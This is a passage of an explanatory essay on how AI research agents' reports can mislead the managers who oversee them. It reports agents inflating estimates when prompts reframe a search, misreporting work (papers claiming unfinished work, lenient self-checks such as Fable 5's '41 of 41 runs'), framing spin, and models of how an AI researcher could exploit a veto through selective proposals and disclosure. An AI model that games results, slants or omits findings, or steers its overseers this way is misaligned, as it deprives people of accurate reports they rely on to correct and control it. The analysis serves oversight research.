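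According to the summary in *Reporting Under Pressure* (Balani and Panda, 2026), the agents' estimates stayed stable under ordinary prompts. When a prompt openly asked for significant results, the agents refused and called it scientific misconduct. But they complied when a prompt presented the same search as a way of reporting uncertainty, by asking for an upper bound on the effect and telling them to explore alternative approaches to find it. They then systematically tried different specifications (complete sets of analytic choices) and reported inflated estimates. The inflation was larger where the original study's design left more choices open.

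A request for an upper bound can be legitimate, because a number labeled as the highest of many estimates does not mislead readers. It becomes harmful when someone copies it into a summary as the size of the effect. The agents' refusals therefore seem to depend more on how a request describes the search than on what the search does to the estimate. Bertran and colleagues' search prompts fit this explanation, because they described the exercise as a "red-team stress test" and included rules against making up data.

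The stable estimates under ordinary prompts are evidence that agents don't p-hack by default. In InnovationEval, by contrast, both agents fished for better scores without anyone telling them to. But the four papers were already published, so the agents that gave stable estimates may have remembered the answers. In pilot runs for the AI analysts study, some agents recalled the published findings about referees instead of analysing the data.

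Randomised experiments can still leave room for flexible analysis, even though randomisation removes much of the need for control variables. A company's training experiments are similar to randomised trials, because the AI researcher itself decides which models get the filter. The widest gap between personas in the AI analysts study came from METR's randomised trial, where the agents disagreed about how to handle task times of zero, what to adjust for and how to allow for differences between programmers. Bertran and colleagues suspect that the size of the gap also depends on how strong the real effect is.

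### Twelve answers to one question in astronomy

Choices made during analysis can change a number considerably even when nobody is pushing for a particular answer. Wang, Qi and colleagues (2026), in *Reconstructing Implicit Scientific Knowledge*, asked agents to reproduce a 2022 paper by Rix and colleagues about old, metal-poor stars near the centre of the Milky Way. Every attempt confirmed the main finding, that these stars are concentrated towards the centre. But the agents couldn't match the 2022 paper's figure of about 2.70 kiloparsecs (roughly 8,800 light years) for how widely the stars are spread.

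The paper's description of its method had left three choices open:

- which stars to include (three options)
- whether to leave out the part of the sky closest to the plane of the galaxy (two options)
- whether to correct a known bias in the measurements used to work out distances (two options)

The team fixed all twelve combinations in advance and ran every one, without using the published value to choose among them or decide when to stop. The estimates ranged from 2.16 to 3.53 kiloparsecs, or 20% below to 31% above the published value. Only one of the twelve was about 2.70, the published value.

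The correction shows how a small technical choice can change a result. Astronomers calculate a star's distance from its parallax, a tiny shift in its apparent position as the Earth goes round the Sun. The distance in kiloparsecs is 1 divided by the parallax in milliarcseconds, so a measured parallax of 0.125 milliarcseconds gives a distance of 8 kiloparsecs. The European satellite Gaia slightly underestimates parallaxes, and adding a correction of 0.02 milliarcseconds reduces the estimated distance to 6.9 kiloparsecs.

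Rix and colleagues mentioned this correction in their paper but did not make it an explicit step in the calculation it affected. The agents had read the number but realised that it mattered there only when they saw how the twelve results differed. An experienced astronomer would probably have applied the correction from the start. The six analyses without it are therefore harder to defend, and the full range from 2.16 to 3.53 exaggerates how much competent astronomers would disagree.

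The range also comes from one quantity in one paper, and the manuscript still has blanks where the names of the language models should be. Leaving out details of the method seems to be common, though. When the team examined thirteen astronomy papers from *Nature*, eleven left open at least one choice that a reader would have to make to reproduce the published number. Kohler, Zollikofer and colleagues (2026) similarly found that when agents tried to reproduce social science results, most of the errors came from papers that didn't fully specify their methods, and fewer came from the agents. An AI researcher that learns to write reports from papers like these may leave out the same details without meaning to conceal anything.

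### Why checking the reported analysis is not enough

Suppose the manager asks an expert to review the AI researcher's report on the filter. The expert agrees that crashed runs should not count, that the two low scores probably came from a bug, that "12.0" is a correct answer and that 40 runs is a reasonable number, and so approves the report. The expert would have approved the opposite choices just as readily, including a combination that would have shown no effect from the filter.

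Being better at finding errors wouldn't solve this, because the analysis may not contain any. The reviewer has judged whether the analysis is acceptable, but to judge how strong the evidence from the p-value is, they would also have to know whether the AI researcher would have chosen the same analysis if the results had looked different.

Rerunning the code has the same limitation. Agents are becoming good at it. In a benchmark by Alizadeh et al. with 221 tasks drawn from 54 social science papers, Claude Code was right on 93.4% and Codex on 62.1%, according to Vaughan. But a successful rerun confirms that the chosen analysis produces the reported number, and any of the 243 analyses of the filter would have passed the same check.

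A reviewer can learn more by changing one choice at a time and checking how the result changes. If the filter's advantage disappears when the reviewer restores the two low scores, the manager should ask why those runs scored so low before adopting the filter. Reanalyzing the results this way requires the data and code, which a manager with only a two-page report doesn't have.

### Reporting all reasonable analyses

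A more systematic remedy is to run every reasonable analysis and report all the results together. Statisticians call this a multiverse analysis, and the twelve astronomical estimates are a small example. They often present the results as a specification curve, a chart that sorts the estimates from lowest to highest, with the choices that produced each estimate marked beneath it.

Such a chart for the filter might show a gain of two to four points in nearly all of the 243 analyses, in which case the manager could stop worrying about the marking rule and the exclusions. Or it might show a gain only in the analyses where "12.0" counts as correct. That would suggest that the filter changed how the models write their answers but did little to improve their arithmetic. The manager could not have seen this in a report of only the best analysis.

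AI agents have made it easy to analyze the same data in many ways. Bertran and colleagues argue that every AI-generated analysis should come with a multiverse-style report and the exact prompts used, because the prompts can steer the result. They also found that a multiverse can be reassuring. When they gave agents one human team's documented method from the referee study and let the agents deviate from it where they saw good reason, the new estimates clustered around the team's own.

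In *Living the metascience dream (or nightmare) with AI for science* (2026), a post on Andrew Gelman's blog, Jessica Hullman describes asking Claude Code for a multiverse analysis of one of her own studies. This was much faster than doing the work herself or asking a graduate student. But the agent summed up the results by counting how many specifications gave significant results, which theorists warn against. The specifications are a list someone wrote down, not a random sample, so the percentage with significant results has no clear meaning.

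The share of analyses that support the filter depends on which analyses are on the list. Suppose that all 81 analyses that accept "12.0" favour the filter and the other 162 do not, so that a third of the 243 support it. If someone adds two more lenient marking rules, one that accepts "12.00" and one that accepts "twelve", and both give the same result as the first, then 243 of 405 analyses support the filter. The share has risen to 60%, although no model has answered any new problems.

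Someone therefore has to choose the set, and that choice is as open to bias as the choice of a single analysis. A set that is too narrow makes a fragile result look solid, and one that includes poor analyses can make a sound result look doubtful, as the uncorrected parallaxes did in astronomy. The search prompts in the AI analysts study even included a request for a short list of sensitivity checks that would reinforce the main conclusion. A manager who didn't know how the agent had picked these checks would see a table of them as a sign of openness. Having an outsider pick the set, preferably before the results exist, removes much of the room for this bias. But even in a well-chosen set, all the analyses share some flaws. If some of the 1,000 test problems were also in the training data, all 243 analyses would be affected.

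When the researcher is an AI, the company can run another check, because a fresh copy can repeat the analysis with no memory of the first attempt. The company could randomly shuffle the labels that mark which models had filtered data, give each shuffled dataset to a new copy, and count how many report that the filter works. Shuffling removes any real link between the filter and the scores, so every such report is a false positive. If 30 of 100 copies reported a benefit, the original report would deserve little trust, however low its p-value.

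This check also covers the problem Gelman and Loken described, since each copy chooses its analysis in response to its own data. It wouldn't require training any new models, but it would miss choices the AI researcher made while the runs were under way, such as when to stop. The copies would also have to mistake the shuffled data for real data. And someone other than the AI researcher would need to hold the data and do the shuffling, so the power to accept or reject a report wouldn't be enough.

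## Framing: misleading with true numbers

An AI researcher that runs one planned analysis and reports every run still decides what to compare the results with, which result to put first and how broad a claim to make. A manager reading a two-page report depends on those decisions even if every number in it is correct.

### Two summaries of the same results

Suppose the AI researcher tests the filter again, more carefully. It trains 20 small models on the company's current training data, 20 on the same data with the filter applied, and 20 on raw web text. Before starting, it names accuracy on all 1,000 word problems as the primary outcome, the measure that will decide whether the filter works. It also names five secondary outcomes, each of which is accuracy on one group of problems. The only group with a significant difference is the 100 hardest problems.

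| Outcome | Raw web text | Current data | Current data with filter | p-value, filter against current data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All 1,000 problems (primary) | 56.0% | 61.0% | 61.5% | 0.23 |
| 100 hardest problems (secondary) | 6% | 8% | 10% | 0.03 |

The AI researcher could open its report with this summary:

> Filtering improves mathematical reasoning. Models trained on filtered data outscored models trained on raw web text by 5.5 percentage points. They also solved 25% more of the hardest problems than models trained on our current data (p = 0.03).

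Or it could open with this one:

> The filter made no clear difference to accuracy on arithmetic word problems, our planned primary outcome (61.5% with the filter, 61.0% without, p = 0.23). Models did better with the filter on one of five secondary outcomes, solving 10 of the 100 hardest problems instead of 8. We tested only small models.

The numbers in both summaries are correct, but a manager who read the first would probably adopt the filter, and one who read the second probably wouldn't.

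The 5.5 points in the first summary are measured against a weak baseline. The company already cleans its data, which accounts for 5 of those points. The "25% more" is a relative gain, and the absolute gain is two more problems out of 100. Relative gains look largest when the starting level is low. For example, going from one solved problem to two is a gain of 100%. Relative gains aren't always misleading. If each wrong answer costs the company money, going from 98% to 99% accuracy halves the cost. But readers also need the absolute numbers to tell these cases apart.

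The first summary also replaces the failed primary outcome with a successful secondary one. Five independent tests of a useless filter would give at least one significant result 23% of the time. "Mathematical reasoning" is again a general claim based on a narrow test.

The second summary mentions that the models were small. An AI researcher that chose the first summary could still put this limitation in an appendix and truthfully say that it had disclosed the limitation. But the manager is deciding about the company's next large model, so the small size of the models tested is one of the most important facts in the report for them.

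Framing can also make a result look worse than it is. Shortening the second summary to "the filter doesn't work" would overstate the evidence against the filter. With 20 models in each group and the standard deviation of 1.3 points assumed earlier, the 95% confidence interval runs from a loss of about 0.3 points to a gain of about 1.3. That range includes a gain of one point, which might be worth having.

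### Spin in medical research

Medical researchers call this kind of writing spin. *Spin in the Titles and Abstracts* (2025) defines it as reporting that stresses the benefits of a treatment even though the primary outcome was not significant, or that distracts readers from inconclusive results. The definition applies whether or not the writer intends to mislead.

Spin is common in human research, and any judgement of AI researchers should take that into account. *Level and Prevalence of Spin in Published Cardiovascular Randomized Clinical Trial Reports* examined 93 reports of heart trials whose primary outcomes were not significant. It found spin in 11% of the titles and in the conclusions of 48% of the abstracts. In 14% of the abstracts, the results section focused on significant secondary outcomes. These percentages apply only to trials with nonsignificant primary outcomes, where the temptation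 to spin is greatest.

To test whether spin changes what readers think, Isabelle Boutron and colleagues ran a randomised trial in which cancer researchers read abstracts of clinical trials, some with spin and some without. According to the systematic review *‘Spin’ in published biomedical literature*, readers of the abstracts with spin rated the treatment as more beneficial by an average of 0.71 points on a scale from 0 to 10. The 95% confidence interval ran from 0.07 to 1.35, so the true effect could be close to zero or about twice the estimate.

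The same readers rated the trials with spin 0.59 points lower for rigor, so they seem to have noticed that something was wrong and still thought better of the treatment. They were also more interested in reading the full paper, which might have corrected their impression, but a manager who has only the report can't do that.

An effect of 0.71 points would mostly matter in close decisions, and the trial measured opinions rather than decisions. Its readers were also experts judging medical abstracts written by people. The trial therefore doesn't show that spin would sway a manager reading an AI researcher's report, though that is a reasonable inference.

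### Verdicts that changed more than the estimates

*AI Coding Agents in Social Science* (Alizadeh, Gilardi and colleagues, 2026), the study in which Claude Code and Codex each repeated the same analysis twenty times, also tested how easily a prompt can change an agent's conclusion. It separates an analysis into two layers. The design layer contains the methodological choices, such as which countries to include and which statistical model to use. In the verdict layer, the analyst turns the resulting estimates into a statement about the hypothesis.

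Alizadeh and colleagues had agents test the hypothesis that immigration reduces public support for social policy. Each agent planned its own analysis, ran it and wrote a conclusion. In the neutral condition, the prompt contained only the question. In the confirmatory condition, it also included instructions to explore defensible approaches and select the results that best matched the hypothesis. Each agent ran twenty times in each condition. A significant negative estimate supports the hypothesis.

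| | Claude Code, neutral | Claude Code, confirmatory | Codex, neutral | Codex, confirmatory |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Estimates that were negative and significant | 18.7% | 26.0% | 23.4% | 24.7% |
| Runs that concluded in favour of the hypothesis | 2 of 20 | 18 of 20 | 3 of 20 | 5 of 20 |
| Plans with an explicit decision rule | 11 of 20 | 8 of 20 | 0 of 20 | 3 of 20 |

Claude Code's verdicts went from 10% support to 90%, although its estimates changed so little that the difference could be due to chance. This was possible because each run produced so many estimates. In the neutral condition, Claude Code calculated about 53 per run, of which about ten (18.7%) were significant. An agent writing a favourable conclusion can therefore find significant results to cite without changing its analysis.

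A decision rule states in advance which results would count as support. One of Claude Code's plans, for example, required at least four of six estimates to be negative and significant. Alizadeh and colleagues attribute the change in verdicts mainly to missing rules. In the neutral condition, 9 of Claude Code's plans had no explicit rule, and only 2 of those runs ended in support. Under the confirmatory prompt, 12 plans had no explicit rule, and at least 10 of those runs ended in support. The number of conclusions that quoted a rule from the plan fell from 10 to 2.

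But missing rules can't be the whole explanation. The fall from 11 plans with a rule to 8 is small enough to be chance. Also, 18 confirmatory runs ended in support and only 12 lacked a rule, so at least 6 of the 8 runs with a rule ended in support too. None of the 11 neutral runs with a rule did. Some of the confirmatory rules were weak. One run announced a rule after seeing that 16 of its 18 main estimates pointed in the expected direction, whether or not they were significant. Another chose a lenient count over the stricter test that its main analysis called for. A rule evidently gives little protection if the agent writes it after being told which answer to find, or can replace it later.

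The experiment covered only one question and two agents, and Codex's verdicts barely changed. Claude Code did roughly what the prompt told it to, so the result is evidence of obedience rather than a natural tendency to exaggerate. When Alizadeh and colleagues told the agents only that they believed in the hypothesis, the number of runs reporting support rose from 2 to 5 for Claude Code and from 3 to 4 for Codex, which could be chance. Human researchers' conclusions can also differ from their estimates. When 73 human teams analysed the same data, the share of their results that supported the hypothesis explained only about a third of the variation in their conclusions.

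The danger is that a manager who checked the estimates would have found almost nothing wrong. The manager could have rerun the code, confirmed all 53 estimates and still received a conclusion that the prompt had determined.

### General claims that the agents' own data contradict

An AI researcher can also report correct measurements and explain them wrongly. Eulig (2026), in *Position*, tested this with a simulated light detector buried in ice, where muons and electrons cause flashes of light. AI agents had to find out whether photon arrival times could distinguish the two particles. One measure that works is the share of a flash's photons that arrive within about a nanosecond of the first, which is higher for muons.

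Three of the five agents that received no hints calculated a slightly different measure, the share of photons that arrived in the first fifth or quarter of each flash's duration. At 10 metres, this share averaged 92% for electrons and 69% for muons, so it separated them well. The agents explained that electrons produce a sharper burst of early light.

The agents' own data contradicted their explanation. Within a nanosecond of the first photon, 37% of the light had arrived for muons and 17% for electrons. The agents' measure had worked because electron flashes contained about eight times as many photons, which made a very late photon more likely. One late photon lengthens the total duration, so the first quarter of that duration includes more of the light. At 25 metres the photon counts were nearly equal, and both particles scored 51%. Someone who believed the agents' explanation would have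 expected the measure to keep working at that distance.

Eulig had put a false statement about electrons into another agent's instructions. The agent checked this against its data and rejected it, but was careless at the next step. It recommended the overall spread of arrival times as the best measure, claiming that muon light has an inherent spread of 10 to 15 nanoseconds. But its own result at 10 metres was 6.7 nanoseconds, barely more than for electrons.

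Eulig found a correct-looking result with a wrong explanation in 4 of 20 attempts by Claude Opus 4.6 and in 3 of 8 by two Gemini 2.5 models. All the attempts came from a single simulation, Eulig classified them alone, and newer models have since replaced the ones tested. The study therefore shows that agents sometimes do this, but not how often.

Eulig also offers a simple check. A reviewer works out what the agent's explanation predicts under conditions the agent did not use as evidence, then compares the prediction with data from those conditions. This exposed four of the seven cases. The other three required someone who already knew a better measure. Eulig devised the checks after classifying the cases, so catching all seven doesn't show how well the checks would work on new cases.

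In the four cases that the simple check exposed, the contradicting numbers were already in the agent's own results. A manager could have found the problem without running anything if the report had included the full table and not only the favourable distance. In the filter example, the AI researcher might claim that duplicates crowd out varied examples of reasoning. If that claim is true, the filter should also help with logic puzzles, and the manager could reject the claim until someone had tested that.

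### What failed in "Into the Unknown"

Of the 135 papers in *Into the Unknown*, 114 failed the integrity check. The reasons they failed give a rough idea of how common framing is compared with other problems. Many papers failed for several reasons, so the counts below overlap.

| Problem | Papers |
|---|---|
| The paper does not match the code | 90 |
| Reported numbers contradict the recorded evidence | 85 |
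| The paper claims work that the agent did not complete | 68 |
| The agent used held-out data during development | 23 |
| Misleading comparisons or conclusions | 21 |
| Misreported baseline results | 15 |
| Hard-coded results presented as computed | 2 |

Most of these problems involved a false statement about the work or the numbers, so they are not framing. Even then, the numbers were often real. *Beyond fabrication* reports that in a sample of hand-labelled claims, about four in five unsupported numbers came from the wrong experiment, measure or run. The category closest to framing is misleading comparisons or conclusions, which the AI judge found in 21 papers (16% of the total). None of those 21 came from GPT-6 Astra, GPT-5.6 Sol or Claude Opus 5.5, the only agents with any papers that passed the whole integrity check.

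The AI judge may have missed some papers with misleading framing, which is harder for an AI to detect than a wrong number. The benchmark's team asked the scientists behind the original papers to review some of the agents' follow-ups, and compared their criticisms with the judge's verdicts. The judge agreed with the scientists on all 41 assessments of whether a paper had achieved its goal, but on scientific quality and impact it agreed with only 64% of the criticisms that its criteria covered. One scientist complained that a paper summarised earlier work without explaining how that work had motivated the new method, while the judge had rated the same discussion as substantive. A reader has to follow an argument in the same way to notice that a conclusion goes further than its evidence.

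The overall pass rate depends on the judge too. When *Beyond fabrication* regraded 30 of the papers with a different model and different judging software, twice as many passed. The total of 21 is therefore uncertain, though the large differences between agents probably do not come from the judging alone.

A working record from *Into the Unknown* shows how a misleading number can arise without any apparent wish to mislead. Fable 5 planned to test four mathematical functions at two settings each, but its launch script included them at only one setting. Fable 5 then wrote a program to check whether all the experiments had finished, but the program took its list from the launch script instead of the plan. It reported that 41 of 41 runs were complete, which was true of the runs on the list, but four planned experiments had never started. A manager who read "41 of 41 runs completed" would have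 had no reason to ask about them.

The team manually inspected 64 of these working records and found similarly lenient self-checking in 58. GPT-5.6 Sol handled a disappointing result differently in one project. Its method missed an efficiency target and performed worse than the baseline on three further materials. Sol stopped trying to improve the method, which counted against it, but reported the shortcomings in its paper.

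### Does training on human approval reward persuasive reports?

Companies train language models partly on human ratings. People compare or score a model's answers, and the company adjusts the model to make highly rated answers more likely. If the raters can't check an answer, they can only reward what looks good to them. This is a reason to expect a model trained this way to learn to write persuasive reports even when the evidence is weak.

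Suppose raters approve 70% of reports written like the first summary of the filter experiment and 40% of those written like the second. Training would make the first, slanted style more common whether or not the filter works. If raters sometimes checked the work behind a report and rejected every slanted one they caught, the slanted style would still get more approval unless they caught at least 43% of slanted reports, since 0.7 × (1 − 0.43) is about 0.4. If the model also lost as much reward for each slanted report caught as it gains from an approval, catching 18% would be enough. Checking a sample of reports could therefore remove the incentive to slant them, but only if raters have access to the underlying work.

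Evidence supports part of this argument. The cancer abstract trial found that spin can improve expert readers' opinion of a treatment. Alizadeh and colleagues cite earlier research in which leading language models changed factual claims to avoid disagreeing with a user, a tendency known as sycophancy. But the claim that approval training has made AI researchers' reports more slanted is an inference, because none of the studies of AI researchers described here compared the same model before and after such training. Instructions to find support, or a score to beat, could explain the exaggeration they found, including Fable 5's claim of an improvement in InnovationEval.

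Some evidence points the other way. Without pressure from the prompt, Claude Code and Codex supported the immigration hypothesis in 5 of 40 runs, about the same rate as the human teams (8 of 72). The agents that Kirgis and colleagues followed replaced marketable claims with negative results, and they presented their work poorly. Both papers exceeded the conference's page limit, and the one on personas had no figures in its main text, while the human researchers' paper had 15. Agents that had learned above all to impress reviewers would probably have handled these basics better. Still, a model could have learned to please the people who rate short answers without learning what impresses a conference reviewer.

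The effect of approval training may also depend on what the company asks its raters. In the cancer abstract trial, spin raised readers' ratings of the treatment's benefit but lowered their ratings of the trial's rigour. If raters of AI reports react the same way, training on ratings of how promising a result looks would reward spin, while training on ratings of rigour would discourage it.

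## What a veto over reported results can and cannot steer

Even if every report were complete and fairly worded, a manager who could only accept or reject results might have little influence over the research. The AI researcher chooses what to propose, and the manager can only compare each proposal with leaving things as they are.

### One proposal, to accept or reject

Romer and Rosenthal (1978), in *Political Resource Allocation, Controlled Agendas, and the Status Quo*, worked out the consequences of this arrangement for votes on public spending. An official (the agenda setter) proposes a budget, and the voters can only approve it or fall back on an amount set by law (the status quo). Many American states held such votes on school budgets.

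The same reasoning works with a single voter. Suppose the company currently deletes none of its training data and has to decide how much to delete. The manager wants to delete 4%, and the AI researcher wants to delete 10% because its instructions reward low training costs. Each likes an option less the further it is from their preferred percentage, in either direction.

For the manager, deleting 8% is as bad as deleting nothing, since both are 4 points from the ideal. The manager will therefore accept anything from 0% to 8%, and the AI researcher proposes 8%, the acceptable option closest to its own ideal. (Romer and Rosenthal assume that an indifferent voter says yes. If an indifferent manager would say no, the researcher could propose 7.9%.) The manager ends up no better off than before the research began, although both sides would have preferred 4% to deleting nothing.

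If the AI researcher's ideal were 5%, it would propose 5%, and the manager would be only one point from the ideal. A veto therefore keeps the result close to the manager's ideal when the two sides want nearly the same thing. It is also better than no veto, because an AI researcher that could act alone would delete 10%.

The result also depends on the status quo. The table keeps the manager's ideal at 4% and the AI researcher's at 10%.

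| Share of data deleted now | AI researcher's proposal | Final distance from the manager's ideal |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 8% | 4 points |
| 1% | 7% | 3 points |
| 2% | 6% | 2 points |
| 3% | 5% | 1 point |
| 4% | No change | 0 points |
| 6% | No change | 2 points |

In the first four rows, a worse starting point leads to a worse outcome for the manager. This is Romer and Rosenthal's main finding. In their example, a highway department wants to replace a bridge, and the worse the old bridge is, the more voters will agree to spend on the new one. Similarly, a company whose model has fallen behind its competitors' will accept results that a company with a good model would turn down.

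The last row shows a different weakness of the veto, which lets the manager stop a project but not start one. The manager would like to go from 6% to 4%, but the AI researcher prefers 6% and never proposes the change.

An agenda setter can do all this in good faith. The typical agenda setter in the 1978 paper is a professional with a stake in the outcome, such as a school superintendent, who may sincerely believe that a larger budget is good for the community. An AI researcher can end up in the same position just by pursuing the goal in its instructions.

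The model covers a single vote and assumes that the proposer knows exactly what the voters will accept. An AI researcher that was unsure of the manager's limit would have a reason to propose less than 8%, because it gains nothing from a rejected proposal. But the model also assumes, in the manager's favor, that the manager understands the proposal perfectly. If a selective report made a 10% deletion look like an 8% one, the manager would accept something worse than the status quo, which an accurately informed manager could always veto.

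### Many valid results to choose from

In the model, the AI researcher can propose any percentage. In practice, it needs an experiment to support its proposal, so how much choice it has depends on how many experiments it can run.

Suppose each experiment tests a different change to the training data. A share v of the results are good enough for the manager to accept. Of those, a share s also serve the AI researcher's aim, for example by making training much cheaper. The chance that a given experiment produces a result of this kind is v × s, or vs. If the experiments are independent, the chance that at least one of N experiments does so is

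1 − (1 − vs)^N.

If one result in ten is acceptable to the manager and one in ten of those also serves the AI researcher's aim, then vs = 0.01, and the chance of getting at least one result that does both is about 10% with 10 experiments, 63% with 100 and 95% with 300. A person who can run only ten experiments will usually have to report whatever worked, while an AI researcher that can run 300 will usually have a result that passes the manager's test and suits its own aim.

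The formula resembles the one for false positives, but here every result can be real. If the manager had someone repeat the chosen experiment, it would give the same result. Correcting the p-value for the number of tests wouldn't help either, because the problem is which true result the manager sees. On average, 30 of the 300 results would be acceptable, and the report might present only one of them.

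Real experiments are rarely independent. If the 300 experiments fell into 30 groups, and all the experiments in a group always came out the same way, the chance would be 26%, the same as for 30 independent experiments. An AI researcher gets less freedom from 300 small variations on one idea than from 300 different ideas.

The manager could respond by being stricter. If only 1% of results were acceptable and s stayed the same, the chance with 300 independent experiments would also fall to 26%. But the AI researcher could raise it back to 95% by running about 3,000 experiments, and the manager would reject nine out of ten results that used to be acceptable.

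More results also bring the outcome closer to the 8% that the AI researcher would propose if it could choose freely. Suppose the acceptable results support deleting amounts of data spread evenly between 0% and 8%. With one acceptable result, the proposal is 4% on average. If the AI researcher picks the highest of three, the average is 6%, and with 30 it is 7.7%.

If an AI researcher wanted what the manager wants and picked whichever of the same 30 results was closest to the manager's ideal of 4%, it would miss by only about 0.13 percentage points on average. So the manager has more to gain from a large search if their aims match, and more to lose if they don't.

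### What a reader can infer from an omission

So far the manager has taken reports at face value. A more suspicious manager might treat every omission as bad news, on the assumption that an AI researcher would have mentioned anything favourable. Under certain conditions this inference works perfectly.

*The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality* (Grossman, 1981) explains the idea with a seller of apples. A box holds up to 100 apples, and the seller knows how many are inside. He may say as little as he likes but can't lie, because the buyer can count the apples afterwards. If he says "at least six", the buyer should conclude that there are exactly six, since a seller with seven would have said "at least seven" to get a better price. If he says nothing, the buyer should assume the box is empty. The seller therefore does best by giving the exact number.

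Milgrom (1981), in *Good News and Bad News*, proves a similar result for a salesman with several pieces of data about a product. The salesman can always disclose everything, so any report he chooses must leave the buyer's estimate at least as high as full disclosure would. A rational buyer's estimates are correct on average, so they can be too high in some cases only if they are too low in others. Since the salesman never lets them be too low, they must match the full-disclosure estimate every time.

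Milgrom also considers a buyer who only has time for k of the N pieces of data, much like a manager who only reads two pages. The salesman reports the k most favourable, and the buyer assumes that the rest are no better than the worst of those. If the manager knows that there were 20 filtered models and that the report gives the top three scores, 64%, 63.5% and 63.2%, they can infer that the other 17 scored at most 63.2%.

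Both versions depend on the reader knowing how much evidence exists. Milgrom notes that his buyer must be able to verify even a statement like "I have reported everything I know." He suggests, but doesn't pursue, treating N as a random number that nobody can check. A manager who doesn't know how many attempts were made is in that position.

Dye (1985), in *Disclosure of Nonproprietary Information*, studied the closely related problem of why company managers withhold information whose release would affect the share price but not future earnings. In his model, investors don't know whether the manager has any information to disclose, so they can't tell whether a silent manager is hiding bad news or has no news.

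A numerical example shows how this protects bad results. Suppose the filter's usefulness for large models is a number from 0 to 100, and the manager initially considers every value equally likely. There is a 75% chance that the AI researcher has measured it. The researcher can omit the measurement from the report but can't falsify it, and wants the manager's estimate to be as high as possible.

In this case it will report any value above 33 and leave out the rest. A report can then lack a measurement for two reasons, each with a 25% chance of occurring. The AI researcher may never have measured the filter, whose expected usefulness is 50, or it may have measured a value below 33, which would be about 17 on average. The manager's best estimate is halfway between 50 and 17, or about 33, so leaving out a value raises the estimate only if the value is below 33.

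The manager's estimates are right on average, but the manager can't tell a useless filter from an untested one. A filter with a measured value of 5 gets an estimate of 33. A filter that an honest AI researcher never tested also gets 33, although 50 would be a fair estimate.

Even partial knowledge of what the AI researcher did would help. In *Investor Sophistication and Voluntary Disclosures*, Dye analysed a model in which investors sometimes learn whether a firm has received information. The more likely they are to learn this, the worse news has to be before the firm withholds it. In the filter example, if the manager had a 50% chance of discovering whether the AI researcher had made a measurement, even without seeing the result, the AI researcher would benefit from hiding a value only if it was below about 23. With a 90% chance, the cutoff would fall to about 8.

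Later models add complications that also apply to AI researchers. Banerjee, Marinovic and Smith found in *Disclosing to Informed Traders* (2023) that a company manager still discloses only sufficiently good news when investors have private information. Guttman, Kremer and Skrzypacz (2011) pointed out that news often arrives in pieces over time, so a manager deciding whether to disclose one piece has to consider what might come next. Similarly, an AI researcher that leaves a result out of an interim report may be hiding it or waiting for another run.

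Even an honest two-page report has to leave most things out, so a manager who assumed the worst about every missing detail would reject almost every report.

### Full disclosure of a lenient test

Even if the company makes the AI researcher report every result, the researcher can still influence the decision by choosing which experiments to run.

*Bayesian Persuasion* (Kamenica and Gentzkow, 2009) illustrates this with a prosecutor who chooses how to investigate but must report the full outcome. The judge knows that 30% of defendants are guilty and convicts if guilt is at least as likely as innocence. An investigation that always revealed the truth would lead to convictions in 30% of cases. The prosecutor can get more convictions with an investigation that incriminates every guilty defendant and three sevenths of the innocent ones. It incriminates 60% of all defendants, half of them guilty,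 so the judge convicts them all. The judge knows how the investigation was designed and still can't do better by ignoring the evidence.

The same numbers apply to filters. Suppose 30% of filters help, and the manager adopts any filter that is at least 50% likely to help. An AI researcher that wants its filters adopted would then choose a test that all useful filters and 43% of useless ones pass. A comparison with a weak baseline might be such a test. A complete record of the experiment would show that the researcher had omitted nothing.

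But here the manager's power to reject can improve the research. If the manager announced that a filter had to be at least 90% likely to help to be adopted, the lenient test would never lead to adoption. The AI researcher's best option would then be a test that fewer than 5% of useless filters pass. Adoption would fall from 60% of filters to 33%, and nine in ten adopted filters would be useful.

That improvement requires the manager to know how often the test passes useless filters, and to stick to the 90% rule even when a filter that is 80% likely to help looks worth adopting. Kamenica and Gentzkow also let the prosecutor choose any investigation, while an AI researcher can choose only from the tests that exist. The exact percentages are therefore an upper limit on what the researcher could achieve by choosing a test.

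### What rejection can still achieve

A veto is most useful against a bad result that the manager can recognise. If the report proposes a filter that removes all medical text from the data, and the company sells to hospitals, the manager can reject the filter before it reaches a product. The manager can likewise reject a sound result with a harmful use. A veto doesn't undo anything that happened during the experiments, but in many cases most of the damage would come from using the result.

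Rejection can also affect what the AI researcher proposes next. In the data deletion example, if the manager always refused to delete more than 5%, the AI researcher would propose 5%, since it prefers that to deleting nothing. This rule is hard to keep, because accepting a proposal of 6% would leave the manager 2 points from their ideal, while refusing it would leave them 4 points away. But a manager who expects to judge hundreds of proposals has a good reason to refuse anyway, because giving in once would invite more proposals of 6%.

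Allowing more rounds isn't enough. Suppose both sides know there will be at most ten proposals. In the tenth round, the manager will accept 8%, which is no better than the status quo. The manager therefore gains nothing by waiting for the tenth round and will accept 8% in the ninth, and so on back to the first. *Bureaucrats Versus Voters* (Romer and Rosenthal, 1979) discusses how a proposer can even exploit a sequence of votes.

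An AI researcher can also learn only so much from a yes or a no. Identifying the manager's goal from 1,000 equally likely possibilities would take about ten answers, and only if each proposal split the remaining possibilities in half. If each proposal tested a single goal, it would take about 500 answers on average. Explaining the goal in a sentence would make most of those proposals unnecessary, but a veto doesn't include the power to give instructions. Rejections can also teach the wrong lesson. For example, a model trained on human approval may learn to write more persuasive reports.

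Rivals can uncover omissions. In *Relying on the Information of Interested Parties* (1986), Milgrom and John Roberts showed that competition between informed parties with opposed interests can bring out the truth, even if the decision-maker is too naive to infer anything from silence. Whenever one side's omission would lead to the wrong decision, the other side gains by supplying the missing information. If the company rewarded another AI researcher for finding reasons to reject the filter, that researcher would have a strong incentive to mention the eight filters that failed.

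But to learn about those eight filters, the rival would need access to the first AI researcher's records or enough computing power to run its own experiments. Its interests would also have to be opposed to the first researcher's, because two agents that both earned a reward when the company adopted a filter would have no reason to expose each other's omissions.

Selection can even make data more informative. Di Tillio, Ottaviani and Sørensen showed in *Strategic Sample Selection* (2021) that a reader can learn more from the highest values in a larger sample than from the same number of values drawn at random. Suppose the scores of the filtered models follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1.3 points. A manager who estimates the method's average from one random score will typically be off by 1.3 points. If the manager knows that the score is the best of ten and subtracts its expected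 lead over the average, about 2 points, the typical error falls to about 0.8. The best of ten varies less than a random score because it is low only if all ten runs were unlucky.

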